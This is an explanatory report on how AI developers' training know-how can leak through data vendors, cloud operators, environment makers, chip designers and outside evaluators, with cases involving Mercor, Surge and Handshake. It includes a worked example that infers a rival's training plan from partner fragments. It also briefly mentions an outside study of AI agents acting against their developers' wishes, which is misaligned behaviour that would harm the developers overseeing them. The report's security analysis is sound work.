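# How AI know-how leaks through contractors and partners

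## What AI know-how is and what counts as a leak

Only a few companies train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and Alibaba in China. Outside firms sell these developers chips and computing power, write training data, build practice tasks, test models and supply software. Through this work, these partners learn something about how developers build their models. Know-how means non-public knowledge of how to build or run AI systems well, anything from a single idea to a whole training process. It leaks when it reaches someone the developer did not intend to have it. This can happen through theft, by accident or when a partner reuses what it learned on the job.

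Handshake AI, a San Francisco company, is one such partner. It is a data vendor, a firm that supplies training data or human feedback, usually through large numbers of contract workers. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT on everything from farming* (2026) revealed its work for OpenAI, drawing on dozens of pages of project documents. Under the name Project Stagecraft, Handshake paid freelancers at least $50 an hour to write tasks from their own occupations, including flying, pharmacy, soil science and ranching. One contractor said there were 3,000 to 4,000 of them. Following Handshake's step-by-step instructions, each freelancer invented a persona, such as a nurse practitioner, and gave it a context, goals, reference material and something to deliver. The freelancer then wrote the request as one professional would put it to another, without guessing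 how much detail an AI might need. Handshake reviewed the work in two rounds, one of them by an expert in the occupation, and OpenAI carried out a third.

A rival who read those instructions would learn how OpenAI's supplier framed the tasks and how many checks each one went through, but not enough to build ChatGPT. This is a modest piece of know-how, and thousands of people outside OpenAI could have passed it on. Handshake also sent freelancers a 439-row spreadsheet of occupations that anyone with the link could open. The spreadsheet included hundreds of contractors' personal email addresses.

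### How a model gets made, and the know-how at each stage

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a computer adjusts until the model does well at its task. A Chinese article on the data trade, 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), compares the first stage of training, pretraining, to reading through humanity's library. The model takes in public web pages, books and open-source code, a slow and expensive process. A middle stage uses selected code, mathematics and academic writing. In post-training, which the article compares to an apprenticeship, the model first imitates experts' demonstrations, then learns by trial and error in reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic scoring. In deployment, the developer runs the finished model for its users.

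*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the US nonprofit research organization RAND, defines an "algorithmic insight" as any novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or some similar quality. The definition covers both the idea itself and the working implementation. It excludes weights, raw datasets and computing power. It also excludes public knowledge of machine learning, unless a developer has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. RAND groups these insights into three categories that follow the stages of model building.

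Pretraining and training-time insights include network designs, ways of cleaning data, tricks that keep a long training run stable, and scaling laws. A mixture-of-experts design, for example, saves computation by passing each piece of text through only a few parts of the network. A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's performance and its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used. It lets a developer decide before an expensive run how to divide a fixed budget between a bigger model and more text. A scaling-law result nicknamed Chinchilla moved the field toward training on more text.

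Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model then trains toward answers that the second one scores highly. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) explains why written grading criteria have become important at this stage. Models could learn programming by trial and error because a computer can check whether a program runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers have spent billions of dollars on having professionals write grading criteria for such work. The article follows one writer, called Katya as a pseudonym, whom the data vendor Mercor hired to do this. She and several hundred others wrote sample questions, then ideal answers, then a detailed list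 of what made each answer ideal, for a buyer her managers called only "the client".

Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its answers. A developer may store the weights at lower precision to save memory, schedule many users' requests on the same chips, or connect the model to software that lets it search and calculate.

The boundaries between the categories are loose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put that surrounding software under deployment in their main text and under post-training in their appendix. They do not match protections to categories, so the inconsistency matters less than it might seem. The same training recipe can exist as code, as a document and in its inventors' memories, and each form is open to a different kind of theft.

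### What makes an insight easy to lose

According to RAND, four properties affect how secure an insight is: size, access, medium and observability. A tuning trick can be explained in a few sentences of conversation, while a custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes it harder to take. Access is how many people, including contractors, need the insight to do their work. Medium is the form and place in which the developer keeps it, such as source code, a slide deck or an expert's head. Observability is how much an outsider can work out from the product alone. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, whereas anyone could notice that reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and try to reproduce the idea.

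Transferability and shelf life affect how much an attacker would want an insight. A transferable method works across many kinds of model and hardware. A method's shelf life depends on how soon a better one replaces it and how soon someone else discovers it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some advantages last only weeks and others last years.

The Stagecraft instructions score poorly on most of these criteria. They are short, thousands of people had a reason to see them, they circulated as ordinary shared files, and the method would suit any developer's model. Only observability favors OpenAI, since a ChatGPT user could hardly reconstruct the review process from its answers. The shelf life is hard to judge because Mercor was running similar work, so other developers may already have had something equivalent.

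Larger insights are harder to steal, but RAND's researchers found no strong link between an insight's size and its value. The transformer, the network design that replaced an older step-by-step way of processing text, is built around the attention mechanism. Participants in RAND's expert workshop pointed out that this mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

### Why weights are easier to guard

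Model weights are files that a developer can keep on a small number of guarded servers, watching what leaves. An insight has no single location, and ordinary work spreads it further. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that has no internal barriers. A researcher on the data team asks a colleague on Slack how a new training recipe depends on the mix of data. She needs only a summary, but he pastes the entire recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. Nobody has acted maliciously, but an intruder now needs only one of those accounts, or the laptop, to get a method that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing.

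Someone who steals weights has a working model at once and can run or adapt it without doing their own research. Someone who steals an insight must still train a model, but can use the method again for later ones. RAND's example is RLHF. A rival who had obtained it before its inventors described it publicly could have made every later language model it trained more useful. The rival would still have needed chips, data and engineers to exploit it, though a thief without them might sell the method to someone better equipped. The two assets are also not fully separate, because someone who has the weights can sometimes work out part of how the developer made them.

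### Leaks, and other ways that methods spread

Theft is the clearest kind of leak. Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a security breach in the spring of 2026. According to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026), the attackers got in through LiteLLM, which is third-party software, and may have exposed sensitive company and user data.

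Know-how can also leak by accident. Surge AI, another data vendor, left material about its work for Anthropic on Google Drive, where anyone with the link could read it. Business Insider's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* describes one of the files, a spreadsheet of websites that workers could use. The files also showed that Surge was working on, among other things, making Anthropic's model sound more human and cite documents more accurately. Surge locked the files soon after the reporters got in touch. Anthropic said Surge had made the list without Anthropic's involvement, so the files may have revealed more about the vendor's methods than about the developer's.

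Reuse by a supplier is harder to detect because the supplier has legitimate access to the developer's know-how. A vendor that has learned from one developer what a good grading guide looks like will probably write a better one for the next. American data vendors also sell to Chinese developers, and in some cases they sell RL environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), a summary of earlier press reports. These sales create an opportunity for reuse but do not prove that it happens.

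A rival can also get the same method without a leak, through independent discovery or publication. Independent discovery is common enough that RAND builds it into the idea of shelf life. The examples in RAND's appendix, including RLHF and the transformer, come almost entirely from public papers, since nobody can cite a secret. The public record therefore best documents the insights that developers or academics chose to share, and is poor evidence of how large or portable the secret ones are.

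Distillation, finally, means training one model on the outputs of another, so that a weaker or cheaper "student" gains some of the ability of a stronger "teacher". A rival that distills a developer's public product copies the model's behavior without learning how the developer produced it, and needs no help from a partner. The line between distillation and a leak through a partner is less clear if an outside tester passes on outputs from an unreleased model, which no customer could buy. Even then, know-how leaks only to the extent that someone can infer a method from the outputs.

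### Hard cases

Stolen personal data falls outside the definition when it reveals no method. Exposing the email addresses in Handshake's spreadsheet harms the people they belong to but teaches a rival nothing about training. The spreadsheet's list of occupations, however, gives some indication of what OpenAI wanted its model to learn. A single theft can also include both kinds of information. After the Mercor breach, ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* noted that it was unclear how much of the exposed material concerned developers' processes and how much concerned Mercor's experts. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared the attackers had obtained process secrets. The pause is evidence that Meta took this possibility seriously, but it doesn't show that the attackers obtained any secrets.

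A dataset that a vendor designs and builds itself, then sells twice, is not a leak either. RAND excludes raw datasets, and the first buyer had no secret in this one. The answer changes if the first buyer supplied the specification. Suppose a developer finds that a certain style of grading criteria works unusually well and tells its vendor to write them that way. Selling the same data again then passes on the developer's finding, even if no one hands over the instructions. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, published in the Russian business press, describes a public quarrel over roughly this issue. Founders of two competing vendors, Micro1 and Scale AI, attacked Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, and Mercor's chief executive rejected the charge that it was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Settling the quarrel would require knowing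 who designed what Mercor sold. Whether a court would treat the design as a trade secret is a separate question.

A chip order is a weaker case. If a developer asks its supplier for processors with far more memory than usual for their speed, the supplier might guess that the next model will be very large but will use only a small part of itself at a time, as mixture-of-experts models do. The order itself is information about computing power, which RAND leaves out of its definition, but the inferred design could be an insight if it were new. In practice, a hint like this counts as a leak of a research direction only, because a rival would still have to do most of the work of developing the design.

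### The argument in five premises

The worry about partners comes down to five claims:

1. Developers need more outsiders from one model generation to the next, a trend called partner proliferation.
2. Those outsiders learn things that matter.
3. Some of what they learn gets out.
4. Rivals can use what gets out.
5. Controls, from contracts to divided access, do not fully stop it.

If all five claims hold, rivals obtain developers' methods sooner than they would have found them alone, and the problem worsens as models advance. A skeptic needs to refute only one of these claims. The skeptic could argue from Katya's case that a worker who sees a single task, and does not know whose model it is for, may know little worth stealing. The skeptic could also point to the short shelf life of some methods. If a rival would have found a method within weeks anyway, a leak shortens the developer's lead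 by only those weeks.

The five claims are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities would be a mistake. A partner that needs a detailed specification to do its job learns more, has more to lose in a break-in, and is harder to restrict without spoiling the work. Not all five claims bear on whether the loss of know-how is growing. With a constant number of partners, the last four would still describe a steady loss. If the number of partners grew while each saw a smaller piece, the loss could stay level or even shrink.

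## Who the outside partners are and what each can see

Whether outside partners learn anything important depends mostly on the work they do. A tester who sits among a developer's researchers is likely to hear how the next model is coming along, but a firm that cools a data center is not. The table lists what a developer has to tell each type of partner and what that partner could work out for itself.

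| Partner | What it does | What the developer must tell it | What it could infer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip designers and manufacturers | Design and make processors | Quantities and dates; for a custom chip, the calculations it must do quickly | Total computing power; the broad shape of future models |
| Cloud and data-center operators | House, power and run the machines | Number of chips, dates, network layout | When a training run starts, how long it lasts and how big it is |
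| Data vendors and their workers | Write examples, grade answers, write scoring guides | Instructions, scoring rules, volumes, some reasons for rejecting work | Skills the developer wants; present weaknesses |
| Makers of RL environments | Build simulated workplaces with automatic scoring | Tasks, tools, form of scoring, level of difficulty | The jobs the next model should do; part of the training method |
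| Outside testers | Look for dangerous abilities and faults | That an unreleased model exists, and when to test it; sometimes internal records | Abilities and release date; with deep access, methods |
| Makers of office and coding software | Store and carry documents, messages and code | Almost nothing | Little from the job itself, but a great deal from the stored files if someone reads them |
| Customers with early access | Try a model on real work before its release | Features, price, limits, release date | Abilities, speed, perhaps rough size |

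### Chips, computing power and software

Most hardware suppliers sell standard goods and need few details from the developer. A manufacturer that fills an order for 50,000 ordinary processors learns how many the developer wants and when. The designers of a custom chip, however, have to know which number formats the developer's models will use, how much memory should sit beside each processor and how often the chips will exchange data. Designing a chip can take years, so these requirements describe models that the developer does not expect to train for some time. The design partner therefore learns early where the developer's research is heading, though only in outline.

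A cloud operator can learn about a training run without opening any of the developer's files. It knows how many chips the developer has reserved and for how long. Electricity use is a clue to whether the chips are training a model or serving users, because the load from serving users rises and falls with the time of day, while a training run draws heavily around the clock for weeks. The operator can then estimate the total computation by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed and the fraction of that speed that training usually achieves.

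The files are still on the operator's machines, which is a separate exposure, though contracts and encryption normally keep the operator's staff from accessing them. Office software creates a similar exposure. The supplier of a chat service doesn't need to know anything about AI, but its servers may hold a training recipe that a researcher pasted into a channel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include vendors with access to information among the 44 routes of attack they catalog, and they list leaks through coding assistants separately. A coding assistant has to read the surrounding code to suggest the next line, so one from an outside supplier may send pieces of a training pipeline to that supplier's servers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make their own coding assistants, which should reduce this risk for them.

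The information a software supplier holds depends on how the developer uses the software. Anthropic kept draft web content in an outside publishing tool that made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. Fortune (2026) found the drafts, which revealed an unreleased model. A publishing tool mostly contains things a company plans to announce, so it is much less likely to contain training methods than an engineering team's chat history.

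Partners also have their own suppliers, and a developer may not know all of them. In a survey for Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British white paper, 78 percent of respondents said their organization had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey had only 18 respondents, from industries such as finance and transport, so it is weak evidence about frontier developers, who presumably keep better track of their suppliers. Sherman points out in *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) that a single supplier can also have several roles. Google, for instance, rents chips to companies whose models compete with its own.

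### Data vendors and their workers

An individual worker usually sees one kind of task and the instructions for it. Katya, the writer who worked for Mercor, did not know whose model she was training. 凤凰网 also describes her next project, in which she judged how well a chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. The conversations looked real, and many were with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practicing English. She might have guessed that the client cared about language learners in Southeast Asia, but the client might just have used the conversations it had.

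Her managers also knew the client, its projects and which work it accepted. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, so its records combine far more than any one of them could know. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes 85 documents, thousands of pages in all, that another vendor, Scale AI, used on projects for the three developers. At least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects.

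Workers who move between projects can also compare them. Smith (2025) reports that contract workers saw more unredacted personal data on Meta projects than on similar projects for other clients. That finding concerns privacy, but the same workers could have compared the clients' scoring methods.

A task description can reveal both a developer's aim and its model's weakness, because developers usually order data for skills the model lacks or performs badly. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who review replies to real ChatGPT prompts. They read the prompt, summarize what the user wants, then rate and criticize several replies. According to internal documents, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop describing itself as if it were human. A rival could infer that the model still did both, though lawsuits had already made the flattery public.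 Project Stagecraft's list of occupations, which pointed to OpenAI's future plans, was probably more useful to a competitor.

**The scoring guide.** A guide is more specific, since it defines a good answer. Some guides are too general to be worth stealing. One Project Lily guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", which any developer could have written. A detailed guide by an expert is more valuable. In a conversation that the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 published as *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (2026), Yunzhong He, who leads post-training and evaluation research at Scale AI, compares such a guide to a professor's marking scheme used by a teaching assistant. The assistant does not need to be especially clever, because the professor has already written down the hard part. Similarly, a weaker model with a good guide can grade a stronger model's answers, so a rival who obtains the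 guide can use it in training immediately.

Guides also show what a vendor or developer allows and forbids. According to Futurism, Surge AI's safety guidelines cover medical advice, hate speech and violence, and describe some cases in which a chatbot should refuse. But the rules a vendor gives its workers may not come from the developer. The Surge spreadsheet that Business Insider found allowed workers to use Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but barred *The New York Times* and Reddit. A rival might have taken the list for Anthropic's own judgment of sources, but Anthropic disowned it.

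A vendor can estimate how well its client's model performs from the share of tasks the client rejects. Suppose a developer pays only for tasks its current model fails and returns the others as too easy. If it returns 700 of 1,000 tax problems but only 150 of 1,000 insurance claims, the vendor learns that the model can do about 70 percent of those tax problems and 15 percent of those claims. If the developer returns 600 of the next 1,000 comparable claims three months later, the vendor also learns roughly how fast the model is improving.

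Rejections are hard to interpret in practice because clients also send back careless work. Some contractors even have an AI do the job for them, and Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that several lost their work on OpenAI's models for doing so. A vendor that does not know why the client rejected something learns little about the model, but withholding the reason has a drawback for the developer because it slows the vendor's improvement.

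The size of an order is a rough measure of how much the client prioritizes the work. Paying each of Stagecraft's 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers for ten hours' work would have cost at least $1.5 million to $2 million, which suggests that OpenAI took the project seriously. A change in an order is harder to interpret. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. The client could have lost interest, collected enough data or found a cheaper source.

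Orders from many clients give a vendor a view of the whole industry. Yunzhong He says that developers quickly bought up the expert scoring guides that were easy to get, and that demand has since moved to coding and then to office work in which a model uses tools. Yiyou Sun, a Berkeley researcher in the same conversation, objected that guides for expert judgment were still far from good enough. Yunzhong He agreed and narrowed his claim to guides for plain text answers. So someone who sees the orders can still misread them, because developers may be buying less of something their models still need.

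A data vendor's work does not reveal the model's architecture (the design of the network) or training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each round of examples changes the weights. The vendor delivers data, but the developer decides which examples to keep, how often to train on them and what to mix them with, so the vendor does not know the overall mix. Sometimes it cannot tell whether its tasks will be used to train the model or test it.

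### Makers of RL environments

Environment makers see more of the training method. Yunzhong He says a complete environment includes the task, the tools, an isolated space for the model to work in and a way to check the result. The check may be a program that looks for a new record in a database, a scoring guide that another model applies, or a person's preference between two results. He says developers have not agreed on the best approach and each wants something different.

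That lack of agreement makes a specification valuable. An order for accounting tasks reveals the developer's interest in accounting, and also its current answer to the open research problem of how to score them. If a client switches from giving partial credit to checking only the final accounts, the maker has a good hint that partial credit was causing trouble.

To make useful tasks, the maker also needs to know roughly how capable the client's model is. A model that always passes or always fails a task gets the same score every time, so it learns almost nothing from comparing its attempts. With pass-or-fail scoring and a success rate of *p*, the variance of the scores is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero at either extreme and highest when the model succeeds half the time. The maker does not need to know the algorithm that turns scores into new weights, or how much of the training takes place in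 its environments.

### Outside testers and early customers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Some of this work happens before the public can use a model, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that another firm ran security evaluations for all three of those developers.

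A tester who only sends questions to an unreleased model learns what it can do and roughly when it will be released. Both facts would interest a competitor, though neither shows how the model was built. Testers still treat them as highly sensitive. Under the policy in METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know an unreleased model's abilities, its testing dates and which company is developing it, and they refer to it by a codename.

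Judging a company's safety claims can require much more access. For its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received a version with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. It also received an internal review and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, get more access still. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises them access comparable to an employee's. They can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build them and talk to staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team had started to receive such access by October 2026. It gives computing and training information as examples of what the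 company considers commercially sensitive.

There is good evidence that testers with this kind of access learn things a rival would want. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that could speed up its competitors. Anthropic has a commercial reason to redact too much, and outsiders cannot check its choices. Even so, developers are rarely this direct about a partner having seen something competitors could use.

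What an outside tester sees depends partly on what it is testing. Earlier in 2026, METR examined the risk that AI agents used by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against those companies' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Unlike that study, a study of how quickly a developer's research is advancing probably cannot avoid the research itself.

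Customers with early access see only the model's answers, its price and how long it takes to respond. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to infer part of a model's architecture from its outputs and response times. An early customer could start doing this before the general public, but its head start would be no longer than the trial, because everyone gets the same information on release day.

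### Arrow's disclosure problem

Developers would prefer to tell their partners less, but the work they need makes this difficult. In 1962 the American economist Kenneth Arrow described a similar problem in selling inventions. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth until it knows the information, but by then it has acquired it for nothing. A developer hiring a specialist has the same problem, although it is the buyer. It must reveal part of what it wants to keep secret to get the right work, and it cannot make the specialist forget it afterward.

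Suppose a developer discovers that its models plan better when scoring guides reward them for abandoning a bad approach early. If it asks its vendor for guides on planning without mentioning this, the vendor will probably leave the feature out. Explaining the discovery would get the developer the guides it wants, but would also reveal the discovery to the vendor. The developer could instead send a few sample guides to copy, without comment, but a vendor good enough to be worth hiring is likely to notice what they have in common. If three firms bid for the job, the two that lose may also learn the idea without doing any of the work.

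In principle, the developer should share detail with a partner until the next piece would increase the expected harm from a leak by more than it improves the work. Simple grading jobs reach that point early, since a worker can judge whether a reply is polite without knowing what the grade is for. An environment maker needs far more detail to produce anything useful. Doing the work internally avoids the disclosure, but the developer then has to hire its own accountants, pharmacists and soil scientists.

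Testing involves a similar conflict, except that the developer shares secrets to gain credibility. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes a person familiar with past dealings who said that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers consider crucial intellectual property. Developers also worry, according to Reuters' sources, that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. If a developer withheld everything useful to a competitor, its evaluators would have less information on which to judge the model.

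### How harmless fragments add up

Arrow's problem concerns a single partner. A developer may be careful with each one and still reveal a plan to someone who can see several. The following example is invented. A developer called Northgate is preparing a new model with the help of three partners:

- A cloud operator has reserved 16,000 chips for Northgate in April and May, and 4,000 from June through August.
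- An environment maker has an order for 3,000 simulated accounting jobs, each several hours long. They are due on June 1, and the software must be able to run 2,000 copies at once.
- A data vendor is writing scoring guides for monthly bookkeeping, with a delivery every two weeks from June through August. Half the marks are for noticing a mistake made much earlier in the same job.

Each partner knows something fairly unremarkable. The cloud operator cannot be sure what the smaller block of chips is for. The environment maker knows that Northgate wants a model that can do accounts, as many developers do, but not how much effort Northgate is putting into it. The data vendor can see that the model loses track of long jobs, which is a common fault.

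Someone with all three fragments can connect them by date and recognize a training plan, including its computing budget and end date. The larger block, 16,000 chips for 61 days, provides about 23.4 million chip-hours and looks like pretraining. The smaller block provides 8.8 million and begins just as the accounting jobs arrive. Two thousand simultaneous copies would be excessive for a test, so this block is probably for reinforcement learning. Northgate therefore seems to be using about 27 percent of this model's computing for reinforcement learning, with long accounting jobs as an important part. The regular deliveries suggest that it adjusts the training every two weeks, and the scoring guide shows which fault it is trying to fix.

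The observer could even guess the model's size. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and training achieves 40 percent of that, pretraining uses about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A published rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each piece of text, and the Chinchilla result suggests using about 20 pieces of text per weight. That implies roughly 530 billion weights and 10.6 trillion pieces of text. But this assumes that Northgate follows the public recipe. The estimate will be wrong if Northgate has found a better one, which is what a rival would most like to have.

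An observer putting the fragments together also has to know that they belong to the same company. A shared codename would make this easy. Without one, several developers might have similar orders and dates, and an observer could mistakenly combine the plans of two of them. A thief who had broken into all three partners would be well placed to avoid that error. So would someone with access to the office software Northgate used to correspond with them.

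### Do partners see methods or only inputs?

A skeptic might object that most partners see what goes into training, while the valuable secrets concern what the developer does with it. That is true of many partners. Makers of standard chips supply a product that any developer can buy. Most individual data workers see a small part of one input, and early customers see only the result. The objection also applies to cloud operators as long as nobody reads the customer's files, though the operators can still learn the size and timing of a training run.

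The distinction between supplying an input and knowing a developer's methods is weaker for data vendors as companies. Their product is an input, but a detailed specification may contain a discovery about which inputs work, and a vendor's managers see many specifications. The designers of a custom chip are in a similar position because they have to know something about the calculations that future models will perform. The distinction hardly applies to environment makers, since the scoring they build is part of how the model learns. It doesn't apply at all to embedded testers, whose job includes looking at methods. Suppliers of office and coding software may have a developer's methods on their servers without understanding them at all.

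The objection therefore applies to most of the people involved, but not to most of the valuable knowledge. Thousands of freelancers can work on a project like Stagecraft and learn very little about how OpenAI trains its models, while a handful of evaluators inside a developer may learn a great deal. A simple count of outsiders would miss this difference, and it would barely rise with the arrival of embedded evaluation, in which Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

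## Whether each model generation needs more partners

The first premise is that developers need more outsiders for each new generation of models. The evidence supports parts of it well. Developers spend far more with at least one large data vendor than they did two years ago, and both Anthropic and OpenAI buy computing from more companies than before. The number of people working for partners has probably grown too, but nobody publishes a count. The claim that developers need more outsiders is the weakest part, since at least one successful developer reportedly buys very little data from outside.

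The answer also depends on whether one counts firms or the work they do. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a maker of RL environments that Mercor's chief executive had already backed. The purchase left one fewer firm to count but the same amount of work. The number of firms involved can also fall when an intermediary is dropped. *揭秘Mercor* (周一笑, 2026), a Chinese profile of the company, reports that Mercor once recruited more than a thousand engineers for frontier developers through Scale AI, then began to deal with developers directly. The same engineers could do the same job with one fewer intermediary.

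Spending and headcount can diverge even more. A Chinese developer with 5 million yuan (about $700,000) could buy 100,000 simple questions and answers at 50 yuan each. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (黄小艺 and 王兆洋, 2026) gives a price of about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of someone doing a complex office task, so the same budget would buy only 500 of these records.

| What to count | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Direction |
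| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on data vendors | $614 million at Mercor in the first half of 2026 | About $361 million in all of 2025 | Up sharply, at one vendor |
| People working for data vendors | About 30,000 a week at Mercor | None on the same basis | Probably up |
| Cloud suppliers | Four at Anthropic | Three until May 2026 | Up |
| Outside testers | Several for each major model | Lists too uneven to compare | Unclear |
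| Layers of subcontractors | Three in one Chinese order | None | Unknown |
| People who see sensitive material | None | None | Unknown |

### Spending on data and the people it pays

Mercor's accounts are the best public evidence of what developers spend on outside data. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* cites financial documents that put gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of it, or roughly $559 million, came from makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. That implies total revenue of about $361 million in 2025, so average monthly revenue rose to about 3.4 times its 2025 level. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026) presents the 70 percent as growth over the first half of 2025, which would mean a much slower rise.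 But Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, also compares the half-year with all of 2025.

Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue, the current rate projected over a full year, was $1 million at the end of 2023, $34.6 million a year later and $760 million at the end of 2025. It then reached $2 billion in June 2026 and $3 billion in October. Part of this growth came from Mercor taking a share of an existing market. No public data series covers all vendors, but Surge AI already had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to a *Forbes* figure that 虎嗅网 repeats, so total spending must have grown more slowly than Mercor's revenue.

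It is harder to tell how many people this money pays. Mercor disclosed in May 2026 that more than 30,000 contractors worked on its platform each week and that it paid them over $14 million a week. That is roughly consistent with its revenue, about two-thirds of which goes to contractors, or roughly $16 million a week in the first half of the year. But the average contractor earned only about $470 a week. At $50 an hour, that is a little over nine hours' work, so 30,000 people would supply about as much labor as 7,000 full-time employees.

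In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), also gives a much larger number, more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". They can't all be doing paid work now, because even two-thirds of October's revenue, shared among five million people, would be less than $8 a week each. Most have presumably signed up and are waiting for work, or have stopped looking.

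The weekly figure, however, leaves out workers who have left. A project codenamed Musen, which involved Meta's short videos, ended abruptly in November 2025. Its Slack group had at one point contained more than 5,000 people. Mercor also replaces workers who can't keep up with rising targets. All of these workers have read some client's instructions, so the total number of people who have done so must be well above 30,000, but Mercor has not published it. There is also no earlier weekly count to compare with the one from May. Revenue growth on this scale almost certainly required more people, though higher pay and longer hours could account for some of it.

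### Clouds, chips and testers

The trend toward more computing suppliers is clearer, at least for the two developers with the best public records. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, as described by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its main cloud suppliers. From May 2026, Anthropic added a series of deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. It runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. Microsoft had exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing until January 2025, and OpenAI has since signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon.

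Outside testing should be easy to track because developers publish a technical report, called a system card, with each major model. Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and, about a month later, Claude Opus 5 both have sections on crowd workers and external testing. Its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 cites findings by METR. These cards show that outside testing has become routine, but not that the group of testers is growing.

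The same testers tend to recur across OpenAI's models. METR tested GPT-5. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which the security firm had also tested. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* mentions tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Apollo Research. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes the UK institute's work on an OpenAI model released months earlier.

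Counting the partners that developers name would be misleading. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reports a result on a test designed by the security company Gray Swan, but a developer can run someone else's test without giving the test's designers access to the model. The numbers developers give also measure different things. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had engaged more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4. For GPT-5.5, Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) cites feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, who may not have been looking for dangers.

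A developer can also share more information with the same tester, which a count of testers would not show. OpenAI gave METR enough sensitive information about GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published results. METR says this condition applied to none of the other reports on its site.

### Why developers turn to outsiders

Data work has grown mainly because better models need harder training material. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told 黄小艺 and 王兆洋 that early data workers sorted spam and marked stop signs in pictures for self-driving cars. Later they chose the best of several answers. Then Mercor began hiring people with doctorates and mathematics olympiad medalists to write solutions and scoring criteria. Now it wants evidence that a good Python programmer can also connect software to a customer-management system and make several tools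 work together.

Once a model can handle ordinary contracts, more of them teach it little, so the developer has to find a lawyer with a different specialty. Vendors also move from one branch of law to another, because they can rarely sell a client the same material twice. This search could extend to many more fields. OpenAI's GDPval test of professional work covered 44 occupations, while Foody counts more than 800 in the United States. Mercor estimates that frontier developers have obtained only 2 to 5 percent of the data they need, though as a data vendor it has an interest in a low estimate.

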